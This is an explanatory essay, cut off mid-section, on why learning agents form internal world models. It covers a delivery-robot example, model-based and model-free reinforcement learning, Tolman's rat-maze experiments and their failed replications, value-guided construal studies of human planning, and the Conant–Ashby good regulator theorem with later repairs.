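# Why learning agents form internal world models, and how goals shape what those models represent

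## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

A world model is something inside an agent that lets the agent predict the results of its possible actions. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs, traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Psychologists, control engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the idea since, often with little contact with one another.

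Does an agent need a world model to act well? If it has one, what must the model contain? For a long time researchers approached these questions through experiments and informal argument. More recently they have also looked for selection theorems, which are proofs that any agent performing well enough on certain tasks must have a certain internal structure. Much of the difficulty is that a model cannot contain everything. An agent has to treat many different situations as the same, and its goals affect which ones it can safely group together.

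### A delivery robot at a fork

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses a robot that delivers parcels in an office building as a recurring example. Suppose that the building's corridors have a north fork and a south fork, which look identical to the robot's camera. At the north fork, the mail room is two minutes away to the left and six to the right. At the south fork, these times are reversed. The robot always passes a red door on its way to the north fork and never on its way to the south fork. Each fork also has a charging point one minute down the left branch.

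The robot is an agent because it receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. The state is a full description of its surroundings at one moment, including which fork it has reached, who is standing in the corridor and which doors are locked. The observation is only what reaches its sensors, in this case an image of two openings. World Labs describe a loop in which the agent's action changes the state, the state produces a new observation, and the observation informs the next action. The state is "never directly visible to any agent inside it".

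The robot's history is everything it has observed and done so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the history at time t as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's history to an action, or to a probability for each action. If the robot reads a destination off each parcel's label, its policy also takes a goal as an input, and the robot is a goal-conditioned agent. The same policy then produces different turns for different labels.

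A goal is a condition the agent tries to bring about, such as the parcel being in the mail room, or more generally a ranking of possible outcomes. Researchers usually express the ranking in numbers. Reward is the score the agent receives at a step, and value is the total reward it can expect from then on. Suppose the robot earns 10 points on delivery and loses 1 point for each minute of travel. At the north fork, turning left has a value of 10 − 2 = 8, and turning right has a value of 10 − 6 = 4. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance on the same task, so turning right here gives a regret of 8 − 4 = 4.

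Some tasks have no natural end, so their rewards could add up without limit. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard remedy, which is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Value is then the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the next. This sum is also the total reward an agent could expect if its run had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

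A representation is an internal condition of the agent that varies with something in the world and affects what the agent does. The robot might have a single switch in its memory that flips when it passes the red door. That switch sorts all the histories that end at a fork into two groups, regardless of the time of day or who was in the corridor. An abstraction is a grouping like this one, of states or histories that the agent treats as the same. Without the switch, the robot would represent both forks the same way although they require different turns, an error known as aliasing. Representations also differ from states. As Zhu points out, the state belongs to the environment, while the agent builds its representation from its own history, and the two need not match one to one.

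The loop places the agent on one side and the world on the other. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. But a real robot is part of the world. It blocks the corridor, runs down its battery and is made of the same sort of parts as the things around it. Most of the theory still separates the agent from the world, because the definitions of observation and action depend on that separation.

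### The argument in five steps

The argument that agents that act well have world models, and that these models leave things out, has five steps, and researchers have disputed all of them.

1. The agent has observations, not states. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' account sometimes registers a corridor as a corner, or a T-junction as an L-junction, and when it tries to turn it may overshoot. The simplest mathematical treatment, the Markov decision process, assumes these troubles away by letting the agent see the state perfectly. That suits chess better than it suits a building. Even an agent that could see every object around it might not know how its surroundings respond to its actions, and Zhu notes that its past would then still be informative.

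2. One observation can come from different states, so the agent must remember its past in some form. Suppose the robot reaches each fork equally often and reacts only to the current image. If it always turns left it scores 8 on half its trips and 4 on the other half, an average of 6 and so a regret of 2 per trip. Always turning right gives the same result, and so does tossing a coin. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that randomness can help where a fixed rule would send a robot round in circles, but that truly effective behaviour takes memory. One switch brings the regret down to zero. The memory need not be a full record, either. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, describe a household program that stocks up on toilet paper when the price drops below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. The program can store all 20 prices, or it can keep one running estimate and nudge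 it with each new price. The single number is slightly off as an average, but much easier to maintain.

3. No situation recurs exactly, so using past experience means treating different situations as alike. A history grows with every step, which means that the robot never has the same one twice. If it treated each history as new, nothing it had learned on Monday would apply on Tuesday. Size comes into it as well: an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Lumping everything together is no solution. Zhu gives the extreme case of an agent that assigns the same internal code to every history. It predicts its own next code perfectly and has nothing to base a decision on.

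4. Choosing between actions requires some link from action to result. If nothing inside the robot connects turning left with anything that follows, it has no basis for preferring left. The link could be a prediction, for instance that the left branch leads to the mail room in two minutes. It could also be a bare score of 8 attached to turning left, or a habit that persists because left turns paid off in the past. The step leaves open which of these an agent needs.

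5. Which differences the agent may ignore depends on what it has to predict and what it wants. A robot heading for a charging point can treat the two forks as one at no cost, since the right turn is left at both. A robot heading for the mail room loses 2 points per trip, on average, if it does the same. Now suppose that the left branch has windows at the north fork and cupboards at the south fork. A robot that must predict its next camera image has to tell the forks apart even when it only wants to recharge.

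The fifth step also bears on how accurate a model must be to count as one. In Zhu's example, a model of the atmosphere captures what matters for the weather forecast and leaves out the rest. *World model*, an entry in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, argues for a definition that allows some error, for instance by including a number ε that limits how wrong the model may be. It rejects requiring an isomorphism, an exact match between the parts of the model and the parts of the world, because an agent typically could not hold such a copy. Even a homomorphism, which merges parts but preserves the relations between them, is usually too strict a requirement.

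### Three meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has become confusing. World Labs notes that people use it for a video generator that produces physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

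In the strict sense, a world model takes the agent's situation and a candidate action, and predicts the outcome or gives a probability for each possible outcome. The candidate action is the important input. Suppose a predictor without this input is trained on recordings of other robots at the north fork, nine out of ten of which turned left. It would forecast the left-hand corridor and usually be correct, but it could not predict what a robot would find if it turned right. Zhu notes that, in general, predictors trained without actions average over whatever behaviour is in their data, which limits their use for planning.

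Others use the term for a representation of the present state. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. This knowledge is useful, but it does not include what will happen if the robot takes the lift. Some researchers nevertheless regard understanding the present as the main purpose of a world model, and prediction as a way to train and check that understanding. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes this position for models of the physical world.

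The term "world model" can also mean a generator, a system that produces simulated sequences of images or states. Repeatedly feeding a strict predictor's predictions back into it turns it into a generator, but a generator is not necessarily a strict predictor. World Labs give the example of a generated drone shot over a city that looks flawless from above, but whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

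World Labs sorts the systems by their output. Renderers produce images, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. A simulator that responds to actions comes closest to a world model in the strict sense. A planner is a policy, though it may contain a predictor. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that this scheme classifies outputs, while a single internal model could produce all three.

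Whether the model is inside the agent or only in an observer's description of it is a separate question. Suppose an engineer wires the robot only so that a flipped switch means left and an unflipped switch means right. The robot then represents which fork it is at and nothing more, and no part of it predicts anything. Someone watching could still say that it "believes" it is at the north fork and "knows" that the mail room is to the left, and this description would fit its behaviour perfectly. A second robot might store a map, look up where each branch goes and then turn. As long as all the parcels go to the mail room, an observer can't tell the two robots apart by their behaviour.

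Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. On their account, the observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead aim to recover a predictive model from an agent's behaviour without assuming beforehand that it has one.

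### Learning with a model and without one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways to learn a good policy. A model-free method learns "a controller without learning a model", while a model-based method learns a model and derives the controller from it.

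A model-based robot would spend its early trips recording where each branch goes and how long it takes. It would then plan by comparing the recorded routes before it moves. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as two separate stages, estimating the model and planning with it.

A model-free robot keeps a score for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every trip. Say the score for turning left at the north fork starts at 0, and the robot moves it halfway towards each result. A trip that earns 8 points lifts the score to 4, the next to 6, the one after that to 7. At no point does the robot record where the corridor went. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, can also learn before a trip is over, by using the scores it already has for the next situation:

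Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the score for action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α, which is one half in the example, sets the size of the adjustment.

If the next label names the charging point, the model-based robot can plan a new route from the same record, but the model-free robot has to learn new scores because its old ones were learned for the mail room. Scores take up far less memory, however. For 1,000 places and four actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has 1,000 × 4 × 1,000 entries, or four million, while the table of scores has 4,000. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* bases the distinction on memory and counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less than the full model would,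 however much data it collects.

Zhu distinguishes between using a learned model to plan at the moment of decision and using it to practice on simulated trips. To plan, the agent typically works out a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, then looks again and makes a new plan. To practice, it trains a policy on trips that the model generates, and the finished policy can then act without using the model. Fast-WAM, a robot controller that Zhu describes, learned to predict future video frames alongside actions, but it acts without generating any frames and performs competitively with systems that do.

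The line between model-based and model-free learning is hard to draw. Many model-free methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent repeatedly trains on. Each entry records a situation, an action and what came next. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that this buffer can be interpreted as a model of the environment, and that in complex environments it can match or outperform an explicitly learned model.

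## Mental models in animals and people, from 1943

### Craik's working models

Long before reinforcement learning became a field, psychologists were arguing about whether animals learn with a model. Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, gave the clearest early account of such a model in *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), which divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside event into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge from the finished design. The designer learns roughly what building a series of bridges haphazardly would have taught, at much lower cost.

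Some machines already worked this way. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, adds together oscillations of different frequencies to produce a sum that rises and falls as the tide does, though the machine looks nothing like the sea. Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, by which he meant that it works in the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". A model can therefore leave things out. For example, the model that naval architects used to test the design of the liner Queen Mary in a tank needed no cabins.

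Craik hypothesised that the brain does the same thing with patterns of nerve activity. An organism with a small-scale model of the world "and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to situations before they arise. This is a world model in the strict sense because it includes the organism's actions. Craik thought other animals had this ability in a more limited form and could represent danger before it came. He also recognised the problem of aliasing, warning that a neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. He admitted that the physiological evidence for his hypothesis was "scanty", and in his chapter on it he does not explain how a brain would choose which aspects of the world to model.

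### Rats that learned without a reward

At the University of California, Berkeley, the psychologist Edward Tolman was collecting evidence from rats against stimulus-response theory, which held that a rat in a maze learns connections between what it senses and how it moves. Some of the theory's supporters thought a connection grows stronger each time the rat uses it. Others thought it grows stronger when food or some other satisfaction soon follows, which would make the rat much like a model-free agent adjusting its scores. Tolman said the theory treated the brain like a telephone exchange. He thought the brain was more like a map room, where incoming signals contribute to a map and the map guides the response.

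In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions, counting each entry into a blind alley as an error. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found none until day 11. The third group had shown little sign of learning before then, but its errors dropped sharply over the next few days. If rewards alone strengthened the correct turns, these rats should have improved as slowly as rats new to the maze. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along and had lacked a reason to show it. Hugh Blodgett, who had published a similar result from a smaller maze in 1929, called this latent learning.

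Tolman thought the best demonstration came from Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran the maze twice a day to each side, and their only reward was returning to a cage with other rats. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

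Scores based on the earlier reward could not have produced this result, because both arms had led to the same cage. The rats had apparently learned what each arm contained and could use this knowledge when their goal changed. But they needed to know only that left leads to food and right leads to water, which they could have known without any idea of distances or directions. The experiment therefore supports a predictive model but does not show that the model resembles a map.

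### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested whether rats also learn where things are. They trained 56 rats on an indirect route to food. Each rat crossed a round table and entered an alley on the far side. The route then turned left, right and right again before a final straight stretch. The only light in the room came from a 5-watt lamp just behind the food box.

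After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths to the table, spread out like the rays of the sun. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Six paths on the left were too short to count, because the room was too small for full-length ones. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 full-length paths, about 8% would have taken each one. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the old route, while 17% took path 1, on the far right.

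Tolman and his co-authors had anticipated an objection that stimulus-response theorists could raise, that the rats had simply run towards the lamp as they had in training. A rat on path 6 saw the lamp at an angle of 50 degrees, whereas in training the lamp had been straight ahead. If the rats were repeating an old response to a roughly similar view, they should often have chosen paths 5 and 7 as well, but only five rats chose either.

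However, the same numbers are also hard to reconcile with the map explanation. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) repeats an argument that critics first made in 1947. The paths looked alike and were only ten degrees apart, so rats that knew roughly where the food had been should also have chosen the paths next to path 6. Either the rats could judge directions remarkably well, or so many of them chose path 6 partly by chance.

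The rats might instead have acquired a habit of turning right, since the training route had two right turns and only one left turn. Kim describes an experiment from 1967 in which rats that could not see out of the maze also preferred the paths on the right. The preference disappeared when the experimenters added a second left turn to the training route.

Attempts to repeat Tolman's shortcut result mostly failed. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and procedure, except that all 18 of their paths were full length. According to Kim, 37.5% of their rats took one of the two paths nearest the old route, and none took path 6, the shortcut. Tolman and his co-authors had predicted that more training would lead more rats to the shortcut, but after nine extra runs still none took it. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) tested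 people in a virtual version of the maze. When a light marked the goal, path 6 was the most popular choice, although only four of 20 people took it. Without the light, one of 20 did.

In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 13 published studies, including the original, covering 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the old route, and in 26% they had no clear preference. They followed the light in only 6%, so the light is not a general explanation either. The original experiment had several oddities. For instance, when a rat first chose one of the short paths on the left, the experimenters recorded its second choice instead, which favoured the side where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that no known difference,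 including this one, satisfactorily explains why the first result was so unusual.

Rats could still have a model despite the failed replications. A rat may know which corridor follows each turn, and so predict a good deal, without knowing the straight line to the food. Other animals may know more about directions. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along direct routes they had never used, though an unnoticed landmark could have guided them.

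It is also unclear to what extent Tolman was claiming that rats have something like a map inside them. Tolman and colleagues defined "expects food at location L" entirely by behaviour. By this definition, a hungry rat expects food at L if it takes the path that points to L when its usual path is blocked. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that philosophers and psychologists distort Tolman's later writing on maps when they read it as an early form of cognitive psychology.

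### Narrow and broad maps

In 1948 Tolman used these experiments to argue that animals form what he called cognitive maps, which can be narrow or broad. A narrow map, or strip-map, contains a single path from the animal's position to its goal. A broad map covers more of the surroundings, so the animal can still find its way when it starts somewhere new or its usual route is closed. Both kinds of map produce the same behaviour until the starting point or the route changes.

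One of Tolman's examples falls between the two. Benbow Ritchie trained 50 rats to find food at one end of a T-shaped maze, then started them from the opposite side of the room with a fan of new paths to choose from. Of the 42 that chose a path, most headed towards the correct side of the room, but not to the food's exact location. Tolman inferred that their maps showed the correct side of the room but only vaguely where the food had been.

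Tolman listed four conditions that seemed to make maps narrow: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of one route, and too much motivation or frustration. He was most interested in the last. He reported that rats that are too strongly motivated while learning a route find it very hard to learn another when the first stops working. He extended the idea to people, suggesting for example that intense frustration can lead them to blame outsiders because they lose sight of its real cause. He offered the human examples as speculation, without detailed evidence.

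This was an early statement that an animal's goals affect what its map contains. Tolman also believed that animals actively select what to learn about. In an experiment by Bradford Hudson, rats received a shock while eating from a cup mounted on a striped pattern. One shock usually made them avoid the pattern. But if Hudson made the pattern drop out of sight at the moment of the shock, many rats showed no fear of it the next day. They seemed to need time after the shock to look for what had hurt them.

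Tolman's claim was about how strongly an animal wants something. He treated narrow maps as a kind of damage and recommended moderate motivation for children as well as rats. But a narrow map can be sensible, because a rat that will only ever run one route loses nothing by knowing only that route and has less to learn. Tolman had no way to calculate when leaving something out is worthwhile.

### Weighing usefulness against complexity

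In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed such a calculation. Earlier theories of planning generally assumed that a person has a complete representation of the problem and saves effort by considering only some sequences of moves, as a chess player might by looking just a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues suggested that people also simplify the representation itself and tailor it to the problem. They call the simplified representation a construal, and they call their theory of how people choose it value-guided construal.

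The theory treats a task as a collection of cause-effect relationships. In a living room, walking into the couch stops you and pulling the coffee table moves it. A construal c is the subset of these relationships that a person takes into account. The person works out the best plan for this simplified task, written π_c, and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the representation (VOR) is

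VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the utility that the plan earns in the real task and C(c) is the number of relationships in the construal. Someone who forgets the couch may devise a plan that looks excellent and then trip over it, so U depends on what really happens.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute of travel and 1 point for each obstacle it takes into account. A locked door blocks the direct corridor. A robot that discovers the door only on arrival has to turn back and needs 25 minutes in all, while one that plans a detour needs 12. A cupboard stands in a corridor that neither route uses.

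| Obstacles in the construal | Utility of the plan | Cost of complexity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Cupboard | −25 | 1 | −26 |
| Door | −12 | 1 | −13 |
| Door and cupboard | −12 | 2 | −14 |

The best construal includes only the door. For a different destination it might include only the cupboard, so the goal determines which parts of the building the robot should represent. Under the theory, the robot can also ignore things that matter slightly. If a wet patch on the detour slows the robot by half a minute unless it plans around the patch, including the patch would gain half a point and lose a whole one. Formal work on state abstraction often starts instead from differences that an agent can ignore without any loss.

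A construal is still a world model in the strict sense, but its predictions are wrong wherever it omits an obstacle that the plan runs into.

To predict what people will notice, Ho and colleagues convert these values into probabilities:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c)/α)

They set α to 0.1, which makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely as one worth a point less. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that contain it.

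### What people noticed in the mazes

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on 825 people recruited online. Participants moved a dot to a goal across an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black walls in the centre, along with blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. In most of the experiments, participants could see the whole maze before they moved, so they only had to decide what information to use. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and the researchers calculated the value of every one.

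In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they rated their awareness of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Awareness was 0.133 higher for each standard deviation increase in an obstacle's predicted probability. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by predicted probability and once by average awareness. The association between the two splits had an effect size of w = 0.52, which is large by convention.

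A second group of 162 people had to plan in advance, because the obstacles disappeared from the screen as soon as a participant moved. The effect on awareness was 0.115, and it was 0.106 when the researchers asked about the obstacles after only two steps, before participants had carried out most of their plan.

Self-rated awareness is a rather indirect measure, so a third experiment also tested memory. Its 156 participants solved "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but stood far from the best path. Half rated their awareness, and the effect was 0.175. The other half saw two locations and chose which had contained an obstacle. A rise of one standard deviation in the predicted probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (a log-odds coefficient of 0.648) and raised confidence by 0.104.

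People might remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they moved past it. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to new participants who watched for a red dot. Another group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path, and so made the same moves without planning them. After the researchers adjusted for these groups' answers, the coefficient for accuracy was still 0.58. The effect on confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, which suggests that much of it had little to do with planning.

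In two further experiments, with 346 people in total, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it, which recorded what people looked at while planning. When an obstacle's predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds that people would look at it roughly doubled. When they did look, they spent about 17% longer on it in the original mazes and 45% longer in the critical ones.

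The most serious rival explanation is that awareness is a by-product of planning. Someone who started with a complete representation and searched through possible routes would come across some obstacles more often than others. Ho and colleagues simulated two search methods of this kind. Two more rivals used the successor representation, which describes each place by the places likely to come after it. The rest were simpler measures, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the participant's path. The researchers put all ten rivals into a statistical model with a version of value-guided construal in which people can revise their construal as they plan, then removed each predictor in turn.

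Removing value-guided construal from the model always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. In the first experiment, distance from the path taken mattered more. Removing it worsened the fit by 1,080 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), compared with 499 for value-guided construal. In the critical mazes, which were designed to separate relevance from distance, removing distance worsened the fit for awareness by 72 points, compared with 484 for value-guided construal. People's own paths therefore predict much of what they notice in ordinary mazes, but relevance also has a separate effect.

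None of this explains how people find a good construal. Using the formula means making a plan for every possible construal and testing each plan in the full task, which is far more work than making one plan that includes every obstacle. With 30 obstacles, there are more than a billion possible construals. Ho and colleagues present the calculation as a standard to compare people against, and leave the mental process people use to later research.

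### How attention limits the choice

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, looked for part of that process in spatial attention. They reanalysed the first two of Ho's experiments and ran a new one with 35 people. If attention works like a spotlight, people should also become aware of irrelevant obstacles that happen to stand beside relevant ones.

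In the data from Ho's first experiment, people were more aware of an obstacle when they were more aware of its two nearest neighbours (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29), and less aware of it when they were more aware of the two obstacles farthest away (−0.13 for each). The pattern remained after the researchers removed the effect of value-guided construal.

The new experiment used some mazes with the relevant obstacles mainly on the left or the right, and others with relevant obstacles on both sides. Participants studied each maze for six seconds while an eye tracker checked that they kept their eyes on the centre. Their awareness matched the predictions of value-guided construal slightly better when the relevant obstacles were mainly on one side. They also solved these mazes faster and by more direct routes. Grouping the obstacles above or below the centre had no consistent effect.

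da Silva Castanheira and colleagues then changed the theory's predictions by averaging each obstacle's relevance with that of its neighbours within three squares. The revised version fitted awareness better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, however, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. The original version did better when they were on one side. This corrects the idea that usefulness and complexity alone decide what enters a representation. Where an obstacle stands also matters, so people represent some useless obstacles and miss some useful ones.

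Participants solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the supposedly ideal construal, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The paper suggests that other factors, such as the layout of the maze, affect both awareness and speed. Participants also solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with little deviation from the best path. The task was so easy that it can hardly show whether better construals lead to better plans.

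A reviewer of the study questioned the spotlight account, suggesting that people may trace a route through the maze in their minds, with attention spreading along it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that participants often noticed obstacles far from their route, which tracing alone cannot explain, but conceded that people might use both tracing and a spotlight. They also describe a 2026 proposal, the Just in Time model, in which people build a representation gradually by simulating one possible path after another, so they would not need to compare every construal.

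### Working out what someone ignored

Experience can also affect what people notice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of a driver from North Dakota, who has learned to watch for ice, and one from southern California, who may tend to ignore it. They add a term for such habits to value-guided construal:

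P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C))

Here C is the set of objects that the driver represents in situation s. The term H_λ raises or lowers the probability of noticing particular kinds of object, and the numbers λ set the strength of each habit. To infer a driver's habits, Banerjee and colleagues observe how the person drives and look for the values of λ that make this behaviour most probable.

The first test of the method used a simple simulated world where reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice carries no penalty but can make the car slip sideways. The method recovered habits about cones and ice well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, but it recovered habits about parked cars less well. Overlooking a parked car can lose so many points that the value of noticing it outweighs the habit, so drivers with quite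 different habits behave alike.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to explain someone's behaviour from the outside, infers what rewards they are pursuing on the assumption that they represent the whole situation. Banerjee and colleagues applied it to a simulated driver that tended to ignore ice and crossed two icy patches about equally often. Even with an adjustable bonus for driving on ice, the method could not reproduce this behaviour. Its imitation mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Predictions can therefore be poor when something missing from a person's mental model is mistaken for a preference.

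The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried it on human drivers. The method assumes that a driver keeps the same construal throughout a trip and that the observer knows the driver's rewards. Without knowing the rewards, an observer may be unable to tell whether a driver who crossed a patch of ice didn't notice it or noticed it but was in a hurry.

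## Whether control requires a model, from the regulator theorem of 1970

The maze experiments suggest that people and some other animals use models when they decide what to do, but they can't show that a successful agent must have one. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby thought they could prove mathematically that it must. Both worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they argued that engineers had treated model-making as optional when it was compulsory. They concluded that a brain that regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently must also learn by forming models of its environment.

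### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator responds to events in a way that keeps some outcome steady. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, an airport, the system S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R is what the control tower does, and Z is the outcome, good or bad. S varies at random with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses R, possibly at random, with probabilities that may depend on S. R and S together determine Z = ψ(R, S).

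Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. Entropy can be calculated even for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net, but it doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as excellent regulation by this measure.

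The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never leaves the outcome to chance once S is known. Suppose S has three equally likely values. For two of them, the regulator always brings about outcome A. For the third, it tosses a coin between an action that leads to A and one that leads to B. A then has a probability of 5/6 and B has 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always brings about A instead, the entropy falls to zero. The same argument works in general, because moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy.

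An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity and removed it by picking one of the actions. The regulator then follows a fixed rule that assigns a single action to each value of S. They called such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

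In some cases the description fits. Let the system's state S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the regulator's action R be 0, 1 or 2, and let the outcome Z be the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. To hold Z at 0, the regulator must choose R = 0 when S is 0, R = 2 when S is 1, and R = 1 when S is 2. Each state requires a different action, so anyone who sees R can work out S. If R were always the same, all three outcomes would be equally likely and the entropy of Z would be 1.58 bits, the highest possible.

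Now suppose that the outcomes follow this table instead:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A regulator that always chooses R = 0 holds Z at 0 whatever the value of S, just as a blackout blind keeps a bedroom dark whatever the weather. The theorem holds because the constant action is a fixed rule, but R carries no information about S. Another regulator could also hold Z at 0 by responding to S = 0 with R = 1, to S = 1 with R = 0, and to S = 2 with R = 2, so that R mirrors S perfectly. Both regulators are simplest by Conant and Ashby's criterion, which penalises no complexity except randomness.

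### The objections of Baez and Wentworth

The title of the 1970 paper refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only some of them. Virgo and colleagues credit this observation to a 2016 blog post by the mathematician John Baez and a 2021 post by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents. Conant and Ashby had partly conceded the point, noting that a regulator that isn't a model can be just as successful, though needlessly complex. Their summary also describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which would mean an exact match, but the proof gives only a mapping, which can send every value of S to the same action.

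In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He objects that "model" means too little here, since a regulator that simply copies S into R would qualify, however complicated the system. He also objects that the proof solves a different problem from the one the paper describes. The paper begins with a regulator that receives information about the disturbances acting on the system, such as snow at the airport. In the proof, the regulator responds directly to S, as though it could see the system's state perfectly, so it has no need to reconstruct that state.

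*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, still accepts the original claim that regulation requires an internal model, and gives a thermostat as an example. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

### A regulator that does not yet know its task

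Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator data X instead of S. If X determines S exactly, the old proof still works, and the regulator takes the same action for any two values of X that imply the same S.

The data usually leave some doubt about S, so Wentworth changed the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The best action can then be found separately for each value of X. It depends on X only through P(S | X), the probability of each possible S given the data. A simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated these probabilities and acted on them. But it need not calculate anything, since a table listing an action for each value of X would produce the same behaviour.

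In the final stage, the regulator receives X first and has to decide what to store. It later receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the task. X is no longer available by then, so the regulator must act using only Y and what it stored, M. Storing information takes resources, so M should contain as little as possible without making any of the regulator's decisions worse.

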